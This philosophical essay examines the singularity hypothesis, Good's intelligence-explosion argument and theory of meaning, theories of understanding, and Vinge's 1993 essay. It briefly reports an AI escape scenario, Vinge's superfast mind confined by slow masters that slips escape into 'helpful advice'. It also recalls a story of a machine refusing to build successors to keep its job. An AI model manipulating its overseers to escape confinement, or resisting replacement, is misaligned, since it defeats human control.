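# The technological singularity and the objection that growing knowledge is not understanding

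## What the singularity hypothesis claims and what "understanding" can mean

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement until human history departs sharply from its past course. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to the idea in a 1983 article, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers laid out the argument premise by premise. More than twenty commentators responded to Chalmers in two special issues of a journal, which Awret (2012) summarised in *Introduction*.

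Some critics of the singularity hypothesis hold that a machine may store, produce and even discover more than any person and still understand nothing. Others argue instead that the growth it predicts would not continue. Neither objection is easy to assess without first specifying what the hypothesis says will grow and what a machine would lack if it did not understand.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

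In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays for and against, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) found that the many accounts of a singularity share two features, acceleration and discontinuity. Something grows faster and faster, and the growth leads to a turning point in human history. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) builds on their work in *Against the singularity hypothesis* but counts three components: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will end in a discontinuity in human history.

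A claim about the singularity needs to name the quantity that is growing, because writers have chosen very different ones. Eden and colleagues list computations per second per dollar, total output of goods and services, and the density of energy flows. In 1904, the American writer Henry Adams proposed measuring progress by the coal that society burned, and his formulas later put the great change at about 2025. Thorstad considers growth in the general intelligence of artificial agents through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build still better ones. Some philosophers doubt that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion. Thorstad takes the doubt seriously but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

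Growth can accelerate in absolute or relative terms. If intelligence rises from 1 unit to 2 and then from 2 to 4, the second gain is larger in absolute terms, but both are gains of 100 percent. Exponential growth adds a fixed percentage in each period, so it accelerates only in absolute terms. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most defenders of the hypothesis have wanted faster growth, usually hyperbolic, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. They also need the growth to last, because a short burst followed by a plateau would change history little.

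The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum growth for a break in history at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, or a hundred to a thousand times. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Neither standard comes with a scale for measuring it. Such machines copy human minds into digital form in the hopeful versions of the story, while in the bleak ones they can make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will.

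*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) has a slightly different list of three: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. The 2012 definition left out superintelligence because it seemed to go without saying. The two lists agree as long as the growing quantity is intelligence, but "superintelligence" in the 2016 sense covers enhanced humans as well as machines. The objection from understanding has little force against enhanced humans, since a person with an improved brain presumably understands things if anyone does. The objection is about artificial minds, and so is the version of the hypothesis that Thorstad and Chalmers discuss.

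### Three ideas under one name

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, his friend Ulam (1958) reported a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. Both seemed to be leading towards what Ulam called "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often treat the sentence as von Neumann's own, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* presents it as his canonical definition, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation. The sentence is also about accelerating technology in general and contains no reference to intelligent machines or self-improvement.

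Since then, "singularity" has come to refer to at least three separate ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who calls himself an advocate of Good's idea, sorted them into schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

| Idea | Advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI |
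| Event horizon | Vernor Vinge | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after that point is unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good | Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence |

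The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observes, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, well past the arrival of machines smarter than people. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can make such a forecast. If Good's is right, progress should have departed from the curve long before then, because machines that think at the speed of transistors would be setting the pace. Kurzweil, who trusts the curves, dates the singularity to about 2045. In an old FAQ, the Extropians, a futurist group, used "singularity" for the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Opponents of the hypothesis expect something close to this.

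Vinge's idea explains the choice of the word "singularity" better than the mathematics does. According to Eden and colleagues, writers on the singularity are mostly thinking of black holes. At the centre of a black hole, quantities such as density stop making sense, as IQ scores might for a superintelligent mind. Around it lies an event horizon that hides what happens inside. The comparison can mislead. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves one could predict only by playing at its level. But a weak player can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win.

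It matters which of these ideas a critic is objecting to. Computations per dollar can rise whether or not any computer understands anything, but Good's loop requires machines to design better machines and to keep doing so. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Forethought divides that work into writing better AI software, improving chip technology and producing more chips, and expects AI to take these over in that order. Philosophers usually use "the singularity hypothesis" to mean Good's loop together with the break in history, and this is the version that matters for the argument about understanding.

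### Knowing that the wiring did it

Suppose a house has burned down and a parent tells a young child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The parent is right, and the child has good reason to trust her, so the child now knows why the house burned down. But the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and could only guess whether this one would have started with the power off. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who discusses a similar case, concludes that the child knows the cause of the fire but does not understand why it happened.

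For a long time epistemologists, who study knowledge, gave this difference little attention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), philosophers brought understanding back into the field only near the end of the twentieth century, and they disagreed about what it is.

For Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding a subject means grasping how the pieces of information in it explain and support each other. Where the information came from matters less to him. A reader whose beliefs about the Comanche are true only by luck could still understand Comanche history, although that kind of luck rules out knowledge. Linda Zagzebski stresses that people who understand can give their reasons. A hatchery worker may know the sex of a chick without being able to say how, but it would be odd to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they can explain nothing about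 it. She also thinks that a person must grasp things first-hand, which would explain why teachers so often fail to pass understanding on.

Catherine Elgin argues from examples in science that understanding can include a good deal of falsehood. Copernicus wrongly held that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle, yet his theory was plainly an advance on Ptolemy's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out her argument that a theory of understanding should allow for such cases. Elgin also ties understanding to abilities such as drawing new inferences and handling unfamiliar examples. For instance, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen.

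Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues instead that understanding is a kind of knowledge, since the lucky accidents that undermine knowledge also undermine understanding. On the view he developed later, understanding differs from other knowledge in its object. A person who understands knows how one thing depends on another, and can therefore work out what would change if part of the system were different. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, replies that a person can have either one without the other. The child has knowledge without understanding. For the reverse, Pritchard imagines a householder who asks a real fire officer what caused the blaze, on a street where everyone else in uniform is in fancy dress and would have made up an answer. Because she could so easily have asked the wrong person, Pritchard denies that she has knowledge, but he thinks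 she understands. He treats understanding as a cognitive achievement, a success that comes from a person's own ability.

All of them could agree that a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook and sees no connection between them doesn't understand the subject. Beyond such cases, the slogan "more knowledge is not understanding" is disputed. Christoph Kelp equates the fullest understanding of a subject with complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and Paulina Sliwa holds that knowing the right propositions is enough. If Kelp is right, a machine would come to understand through the growth of its knowledge, provided its beliefs depended on one another as the facts do. The child in the burned house may also be closer to understanding than Pritchard allows. Grimm points out that a colleague who arrives late and says "traffic" seems to convey her understanding in one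 word, provided the listener already has the background to use it. The child lacks most of the background needed to understand the fire, which suggests that the child and the listener differ in degree.

### Four senses of understanding

Critics who say that machines do not understand often mean a kind of understanding that these epistemologists set aside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, separates the epistemologists' topic from competence with words and their meanings, which belongs to the philosophy of language. The word "understanding" can refer to at least four different things.

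Explanatory grasp is understanding as the ability to see how facts fit together, explain them and apply them to new cases. On Alison Hills's fairly concrete account, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and put the explanation in her own words. She can also reason from the explanation to the fact and back, both in this case and in a similar one. An examiner could test each of these abilities. Kelp objects that an all-knowing being might do nothing and draw no inferences, yet surely understand everything. A defender of Hills could answer that the being would still have these abilities without using them.

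A system has meaning, or semantic understanding, when its thoughts or symbols are about something for the system itself. A road sign means something to drivers but not to itself. The worry is that a computer's symbols might also have meaning only for the people who use them.

Awareness is a conscious experience of seeing that something is so. Awret reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, in her reply to Chalmers, considers consciousness crucial for understanding. Philosophers of science have mostly moved away from this view. Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. There is everyday evidence that it is not sufficient. The psychologist Frank Keil finds that people commonly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift but turn out to be badly wrong, and conspiracy theorists also have a strong feeling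 of understanding. Experience may still be important, but a machine's lack of feeling does not settle whether it can grasp explanations.

Perceptual grounding is the connection between a concept and the perception and action through which one encounters its object. Francis Heylighen, another of Chalmers's respondents, comes close to making it a condition of intelligence. He regards the brain as inseparable from its surroundings and expects that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable.

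One example is enough to distinguish the four. A program could predict eclipses from a list of past ones and the rule that they recur after about 18 years and 11 days. It would get most of its dates right for generations, but it would have no explanatory grasp, because neither the list nor the rule explains why eclipses happen. It could not work out, for example, that a solar eclipse would occur every month if the Moon's orbit were not tilted relative to the Earth's.

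A simulation of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon could replace the list. If the tilt were removed, the simulation would produce the monthly eclipses. Given a date on which the sky went dark, it would compute the alignment responsible. That covers a fair part of what Hills asks for, at least in this small domain. But a number in the computer's memory stands for the Moon only because a programmer decided that it should. The same arithmetic would work for three imaginary bodies in a video game. A critic can reasonably say that the numbers mean nothing to the machine, even though the programmer uses them to represent the Moon.

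A camera and a motor would let the machine turn towards the Sun, register the dimming and correct its own figures when they are wrong. It would then have some perceptual grounding, though a thin kind. Some philosophers would also say that its numbers had begun to mean the Moon for the machine itself, while others would say that the extra wiring changes nothing. Whether the machine is aware is a further question, since all of this could happen without any experience.

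Experience and explanation can also occur separately in people. A toddler watching an eclipse perceives and experiences it but has no idea why it is getting dark. An astronomer blind from birth can explain the eclipse and knows what she is talking about, though she has never seen the Moon.

### Two objections that do not need each other

The objection from understanding holds that more knowledge or better performance does not amount to understanding, so the hypothesis promises something machines will lack. Because "understanding" has four senses, the objection takes different forms that call for different evidence. If a critic means explanatory grasp, failures on unfamiliar problems support the objection, and it weakens if those failures stop. If the critic means awareness, no such test can support or refute it.

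The objection from growth is that self-improvement will slow down rather than run away, regardless of what machines understand. Both objections appeared in the replies to Chalmers. Greenfield appealed to consciousness, while the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design intelligent machines. Aleksander's point would hold even if all those machines were conscious.

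The two objections are logically independent. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human general intelligence, but he still rejects the hypothesis, largely because he expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last. He attributes that difficulty to the problems themselves, so even a machine with perfect understanding would face it. Conversely, someone could agree with every critic of machine understanding and still expect an intelligence explosion, because a better program is still better even if the program that wrote it has no inner life.

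If designing better AI takes a kind of understanding that machines lack, that lack is a reason to expect the growth to stall. But this argument needs an extra premise about what design requires. The premise is plausible for explanatory grasp, since a designer who cannot tell what would happen if a part were different will not get far except by trial and error. It is much harder to see why design should require awareness.

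## Good's 1965 argument and the place of meaning in it

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, discusses the intelligence explosion in a single paragraph. Most of its more than fifty pages are about how a brain or a machine could store the meanings of statements and recall them later. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to work with meanings because he thought it would be uneconomical to do without them.

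### The explosion in six steps

The famous paragraph leaves some of its premises unstated. With those put in, the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. (This is Good's definition.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. *Unstated:* skill at design is a single ability, and it rises with the rest of intelligence from each machine to the next.
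5. *Unstated:* each new machine is worth what it costs, so someone or something builds it.
6. So better machines keep following one another in an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 compares the machine's designs with human ones, but an explosion requires each machine to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, a reprint of his 2010 paper, supplies the missing step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people, it can design a machine better than any they can, and therefore more intelligent than itself. Chalmers then applies the same reasoning to each successive machine.

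The repetition depends on step 4. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so the first machine must be a superb designer, but the definition doesn't ensure that its successors will be better ones. If the first machine produced one that proved theorems twice as fast but was no better at inventing computers, that would be an improvement, yet the chain could still stop there. Design may also involve several abilities. Good expected the designers of his machine to need speculation, theory and experiment, and he warned that without advances in theory the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive. A machine could surpass everyone at theory and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Chalmers later turned a stronger form of step 4 into an explicit premise, the proportionality thesis.

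Nearly all of Good's other remarks on cost concern the first machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would produce an ultraintelligent one. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had been even more hopeful, writing that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, a small percentage more would get them to the baby Newton. He supported neither estimate with a calculation.

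Good's estimate of the benefits was partly a joke. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, so Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million Keyneses, or one "megakeynes", while admitting that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a Keynes. On those numbers, the investment would break even with a one in a billion chance of success. These figures don't show that a tenth machine would be worth the resources the ninth had used to design it.

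Good comes closest to that question when he guesses at the value of good design. He suggests that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be able to learn to become ultraintelligent, and so might a carelessly designed one with 10¹³. If so, good design can eliminate 9,999 of every 10,000 components. But once one designer has done this, the next has much less waste left to remove. Thorstad's objection that the singularity hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth applies especially to this step.

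A machine might also be able to design a better machine but refuse to do so. Good recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

Good had already considered, in the 1962 chapter, that the whole argument might fail because machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People would then have to be content with machines that combine an immense memory with a "modicum of intelligence". These would transform research and trade, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of their work would look uninspired beside that of gifted people. Critics of the singularity hypothesis describe a very similar machine. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. An editorial note printed under his closing paragraph suggests,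 however, that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very difficult fields, because they can get clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

Most readers know the argument only from quotations. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that these usually omit the paper's opening sentence and a proviso. In the opening sentence, Good claims that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The proviso is that the machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation stops just before those words. In a short autobiography from 1998, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". The much-quoted paragraph also does not mention meaning,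 which is the subject of the rest of the paper.

### A hundred ways to say the same thing

Good thought the machine would have to be good at ordinary language, so that a human instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought that natural language might be an essential part of scientific imagination, and that a machine was unlikely to handle language well if its designers ignored semantics, the study of meaning.

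Good's explanation of the purpose of meaning begins with noisy signals. A relay that receives a blurred electrical pulse can send on a clean one. Good calls this regeneration, and he finds it at every level of language. Nobody says a word twice in exactly the same way, but a listener remembers the word rather than its exact sound. Meaning is the last stage of this process, and each stage leaves people less to store. They often remember for years what an explanation meant, but seldom its wording.

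To estimate the saving, Good supposes that every proposition can be worded in 100 ways and that a brain without meanings would store each wording separately. Such a brain would need 200 entries instead of two to store the propositions that the baker is closed on Sundays and that the family needs bread by Saturday. For any wording of the first to bring to mind any wording of the second, it would also need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links, where one link between two meanings would do. For N pairs of associated propositions, it would need 10,000N links instead of N.

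Good says his figure of 100 is a pure guess. But the saving in links is always the square of the saving in entries, so even ten wordings per meaning would multiply the links by a hundred. He thinks the links matter most in long-term memory, because recalling one fact usually requires having several others in mind. But in experiments he cites on immediate memory, people who had just seen up to fifty words could repeat nonsense about as well as sense, as long as the nonsense had roughly the word patterns of English.

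The arithmetic shows that a machine gains by treating equivalent wordings as one item, but not that the item has to be a meaning in any rich sense, since a catalogue number shared by all 100 wordings would save just as much. The hard part is working out which wordings should share a number. Good discusses one way to do this, a "canonical language" in which every statement has a single standard form. He thinks designing one would be extremely difficult, perhaps logically impossible, and might require an ultraintelligent machine. Another option is to identify a statement's meaning with the whole class of statements equivalent to it. This definition makes no reference to the outside world, so it might suit a machine that has little contact with it. But equivalence in real languages is loose. One sentence may count as equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, although the first and third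 clearly differ.

Single words also have imprecise meanings. Good follows the philosopher John Wisdom, who said that something counts as a cow if it has enough of a cow's properties, with perhaps no single property being essential. The evidence is also circular. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four things like legs, and each of these is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something like a cow rather than something like a table. Good thought a network could settle such questions by weighing all the probabilities together, which a dictionary definition cannot do.

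### What a statement does to the next thought

Good turned to the psychologist Donald Hebb for a physical account of meaning. Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a large group of nerve cells firing together, a "cell assembly". In Good's version, one assembly dominates the cortex for about half a second. When it breaks up, parts of it stay active, typically for about ten seconds, and help determine which assembly fires next. A statement that someone has just heard therefore leaves them, for a while, with tendencies to think one thing and not another. Good proposes that these tendencies are what the statement means to that person.

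He puts this into a formula, numbered 7.1 in the paper. Let H be the statement, T the sequence of thoughts leading up to it, G the listener's frame of mind, and A a possible next thought. The formula compares the probability of A when someone tells the listener H with its probability when someone tells the listener that H is false:

$\log \dfrac{P(A \mid T, G, H)}{P(A \mid T, G, \text{not-}H)}$

Suppose H is "It's raining" and the listener is about to leave the house. The probability that she thinks next of her umbrella is 0.4 if she hears H and 0.05 if she hears that it isn't raining. The ratio is 8, and its logarithm to base 2 is 3. For the thought of sunglasses, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.16, which gives a ratio of one eighth and a logarithm of −3. She may be equally likely in both cases to wonder next whether she has locked the back door, which gives a logarithm of 0.

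The meaning of "It's raining" is the complete set of these numbers, for every possible next thought, after every train of thought and in every frame of mind. Because the numbers are logarithms, those for "It isn't raining" are the same ones with their signs reversed, so a statement and its denial have exactly opposite meanings.

A second formula measures how much effect the statement has by comparing hearing H with hearing nothing. If the woman can already hear rain on the window, she might think of her umbrella with a probability of 0.38 before anyone speaks. The statement raises this only to 0.4, and the logarithm is about 0.07. She has learned almost nothing, but the meaning of "It's raining" hasn't changed. Good therefore prefers to compare the statement with its denial, because what a person believed beforehand should have little to do with what a sentence means.

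Good offers the formula as a first approximation. It counts every influence that a sentence has on thought, including some that nobody would call part of its meaning. If "It's raining" reminds a listener of a childhood holiday in Wales, the formula includes that memory in the sentence's meaning. Good partly accepts this, since he wants the subjective meaning that a statement has for one person or machine on one occasion. For literal meaning, he suggests including only "literal-minded" people and robots, which would exclude poetic associations. But choosing them requires already knowing which associations are literal.

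### Teaching a network, and the hollow victory

Engineers using a canonical language would have to solve every problem of semantics before the machine could work, but Good believed that a neural network could learn most of the semantics itself from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. The connections between its artificial neurons would have a small chance of strengthening after a successful use and of weakening after a long period without use. He claimed only that his theory gave this belief some intuitive justification, and he expected the experiments to be laborious and expensive.

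Good thought the network should learn from more than words, because a child first connects words with things and activities, and only later with other words. So the machine should have a visual field, a sense of touch, and perhaps artificial limbs, partly so that a human could teach it more easily. He considered a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and speech sounds more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. If that is right, he thought, most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

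Good wanted the network to learn more than which words occur together. A person who has never come across "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that "ferry" goes with "fare" as "bus" does. The simplest learning machines of the time relied on frequencies alone and would have missed the connection. Good thought that a network could find it by grouping things that behave alike, and people might call this group "vehicle". This is a modest form of what the previous section called explanatory grasp, since the network would apply what it learned in one case to a new one.

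Good's remarks on chess reflect the same concern. A program with a large store of opening moves would sometimes beat a grandmaster with a trap from its memory, which Good calls a "hollow victory". His remedy is "randomized chess", in which the players shuffle White's back row before the game, keeping the bishops on opposite colours, and set up Black's pieces as a mirror image. That gives 2,880 arrangements, or 1,440 if left-right reflections count as the same. A store of standard openings is then nearly useless, but the general principles of chess are unchanged.

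Good therefore agreed with later critics that a large store of answers is no proof of intelligence. But he did not think of routine and imagination as opposites. He observed that much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master, and that a program with a master's routines may look imaginative even to its programmer. The stored trap is no sign of intelligence because it fails as soon as the pieces stand on different squares, whereas a master's routines also work in positions the master has never seen. Randomized chess can reveal that difference, but only through the results of games, so it cannot resolve the doubts of a critic who thinks that even a perfect player might understand nothing.

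### How the forecasts turned out

Good predicted more than once when his machine would arrive. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", assuming it would come within a century at all. That put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978. In 1965 he called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still referred to a machine within a few decades.

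The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. By December 2026 AI systems could do a great deal of intellectual work better than most people, but none met Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass everyone at all intellectual work. A forecast of "more probable than not" can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. His 1959 forecast is harder to excuse because its range was so narrow. These misses count against his confidence that he could predict the date from an estimate of brain cells and component prices, but they do not refute the six-step argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

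His assumption about neural networks held up much better. It was not an obvious one to make, and he had not always been enthusiastic about them. When he reviewed the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's simple learning network, in 1959, the first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was having "selected a good name". Barrat quotes him recalling that networks had seemed as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. By 1965 he assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural net with millions of units working in parallel. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks running on highly parallel hardware.

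Some details turned out differently from what Good expected. He thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, and that the network would learn about objects before language. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and reinforcement usually comes later in their training. Their success supports his belief that a network could become fluent without its designers first developing a theory of semantics. It gives weaker support to his claims that the network would learn through reinforcement and that a machine needs to learn about objects first. People still disagree about whether such a network has learned meanings or only how to use words.

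### Would this count as understanding?

Good's account of meaning would not satisfy someone who means awareness by "understanding", and he did not intend it to. He suggests that people overlook the economy of meaning because they associate meaning with the metaphysical nature of consciousness. "Perhaps there is nothing more important than metaphysics," he writes, but a builder of artificial intelligence has to represent meaning in some physical form. His formula contains only probabilities of thoughts, so if two machines had the same probabilities and only one was conscious, every statement would have the same meaning for both.

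Good proposes that people feel they have understood a statement when they recognise that it has changed their thoughts or their readiness to act in the way the speaker seems to have intended. A machine could track its own changes of state in much the same way. Someone who takes understanding to mean awareness will reply that the machine could do this without feeling anything, and nothing in the paper rules that out.

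The 1959 lecture defines a machine's understanding more bluntly, as "adequate symbolizing, or coding, or classification" of the things it senses. Good thought that, for people, the difference between understanding and merely behaving correctly is mainly the ability to put the matter into words. One of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his school, an exceptionally intelligent boy, could not explain what he did in the water. But if the verbal test also applied to machines, a program that wrote fluently about breast-stroke would understand it better than the boy did, and many people would say the opposite is true.

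Critics concerned with meaning rather than awareness object that the formula connects thoughts only with other thoughts, not with things such as cows or umbrellas. The same objection applies to the eclipse simulation. The philosopher John Searle, who holds that running a program is never enough for meaning, would say that Good had described only how statements manipulate symbols. The eyes and limbs Good wanted for his machine would give it some perceptual grounding, but Searle would not accept that as an answer.

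In the 1962 chapter, Good answers a related objection, that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replies that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might be able to feel after all. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines behave as if motivated. But if an ultraintelligent machine could feel pain, Good wrote in 1965, its owners would have to consider whether they had any right to dismantle it once it was obsolete.

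## Vinge's 1993 essay and the critics he thought could refute it

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) accepted Good's runaway, but he described more ways for it to start, predicted when it would start and denied that anyone could foresee what came afterwards. He also doubted Good's assumption that an ultraintelligent machine would have owners, writing that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or robins. He named two critics whose arguments, if sound, might mean that the runaway would never start.

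### Four routes and a date

Vinge listed four ways technology could produce minds greater than human ones. Engineers could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up". The links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human brain. Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably much easier than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He thought that even in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

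Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that progress would speed up. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads. A hunter, for example, can imagine the ice breaking and stay off it. People can therefore solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would leave the human past as far behind as humans have left the lower animals.

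The analogy depends on understanding more than Vinge acknowledges. Working out what would happen if something were different is a large part of understanding, so the step from natural selection to foresight changed the method as well as the speed. A faster version of the same method would not necessarily bring another leap of that size. In an email list discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years in which brains ran no faster, while computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computing power might have to pass some threshold before it made a difference.

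Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because an acquaintance had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. He relied largely on the trend in hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines had agreed that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain.

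The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling made fun of the forecast in a 2004 talk that the Long Now Foundation (2004) summarised, observing that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. But Vinge's period had not yet begun. In December 2026 it still had four years to run, and Vinge had been right only about the easier half of his forecast, that the predicted event would not happen before 2005.

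### A thousand years of a dog's life

Vinge distinguishes between two kinds of superhuman mind while discussing whether such minds could be confined. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every day that passed outside, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years' worth of thinking time. Sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also made escape possible.

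Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind much like a human one but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind. He finds it hard to say what strongly superhuman minds would be like, though he expects them to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. To show that the difference matters, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

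Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no, so his dog example is a version of the objection from understanding, from the best-known advocate of the singularity. It implies that more thinking of the same kind does not become insight, however fast it goes. He offers no argument for this beyond the example, but the example is persuasive. It also gives some support to Max More, a futurist who commented on Vinge's ideas in 1998. More readily accepted that machines would reach the human level but doubted that superintelligence would follow. According to Vinge, most people he met doubted the first step but readily accepted the second.

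The dog example is awkward for some critics of AI, however. A dog perceives the world, acts in it and presumably has experiences, all of which these critics say a computer lacks, yet after a thousand years it would still be unable to grasp explanations. Vinge adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Training a neural network changes the strength of its connections, so a language model that improves through training is more like the rewired dog than the one that is only sped up. Vinge and the critics he named disagree about whether any amount of rewiring could give a program understanding.

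In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch points out that early humans could think, yet spent hundreds of thousands of years in near stasis. He blames cultures that suppressed every new idea. If he is right, a thousand years of human thinking, run at high speed, could also produce very little unless the thinkers were free to criticise the ideas they had inherited.

### If Searle or Penrose is right

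In a section on whether the singularity can be avoided, Vinge allows that it may never happen. He mentions the "widely respected arguments" of Searle and of the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human mathematical insight is not algorithmic. The participants in the 1992 workshop mostly rejected such views. They agreed that a mind doesn't need a biological body. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might have had ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain. Vinge writes that "we might never see a Singularity" if that minority is right, or if Penrose or Searle is.

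These possibilities would have different results, though he treats them as if they wouldn't. If neurons are that powerful, engineers need better hardware and may eventually get it. Penrose's view implies that mathematicians can do things computers can't, so it predicts observable failures. Searle's view predicts no failures, because a program could in principle do everything a person does, including designing better chips, and still understand nothing.

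Vinge also conceded more than he had to, since two of his four routes start from human beings, who already understand things.

### The symptoms and the record

Vinge thought that if the singularity were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

This is the easiest of his symptoms to check. Clock speeds did level off almost on schedule. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor in 2004, and speeds have risen only slowly since. But the main obstacle was heat, and manufacturers got round it by making many processors work side by side. The fastest supercomputer of June 1993, Thinking Machines' own CM-5, carried out about 60 billion calculations a second on the standard test. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, reached 1.7 billion billion, nearly 30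 million times as many. That is more than seven of the ten orders of magnitude that worried the minority at the workshop.

Chip design has also been partly automated. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues, noted that engineers were already using each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. Software now arranges billions of transistors that no team could place by hand. Engineers still make many of the main decisions, though AI has begun to help with those too. So the symptom has not appeared, which is evidence against the idea that design could not be automated, but not against Searle's argument.

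Vinge also expected commercial signal processing to become "awesome", and it did. Phones remove background noise from calls and turn speech into text. But the same would have happened on the way to a singularity, so this symptom doesn't distinguish between the two futures. He expected people to see the period as a golden age and also as the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Whether it is a golden age is subjective, but technical progress had plainly not ended by 2026.

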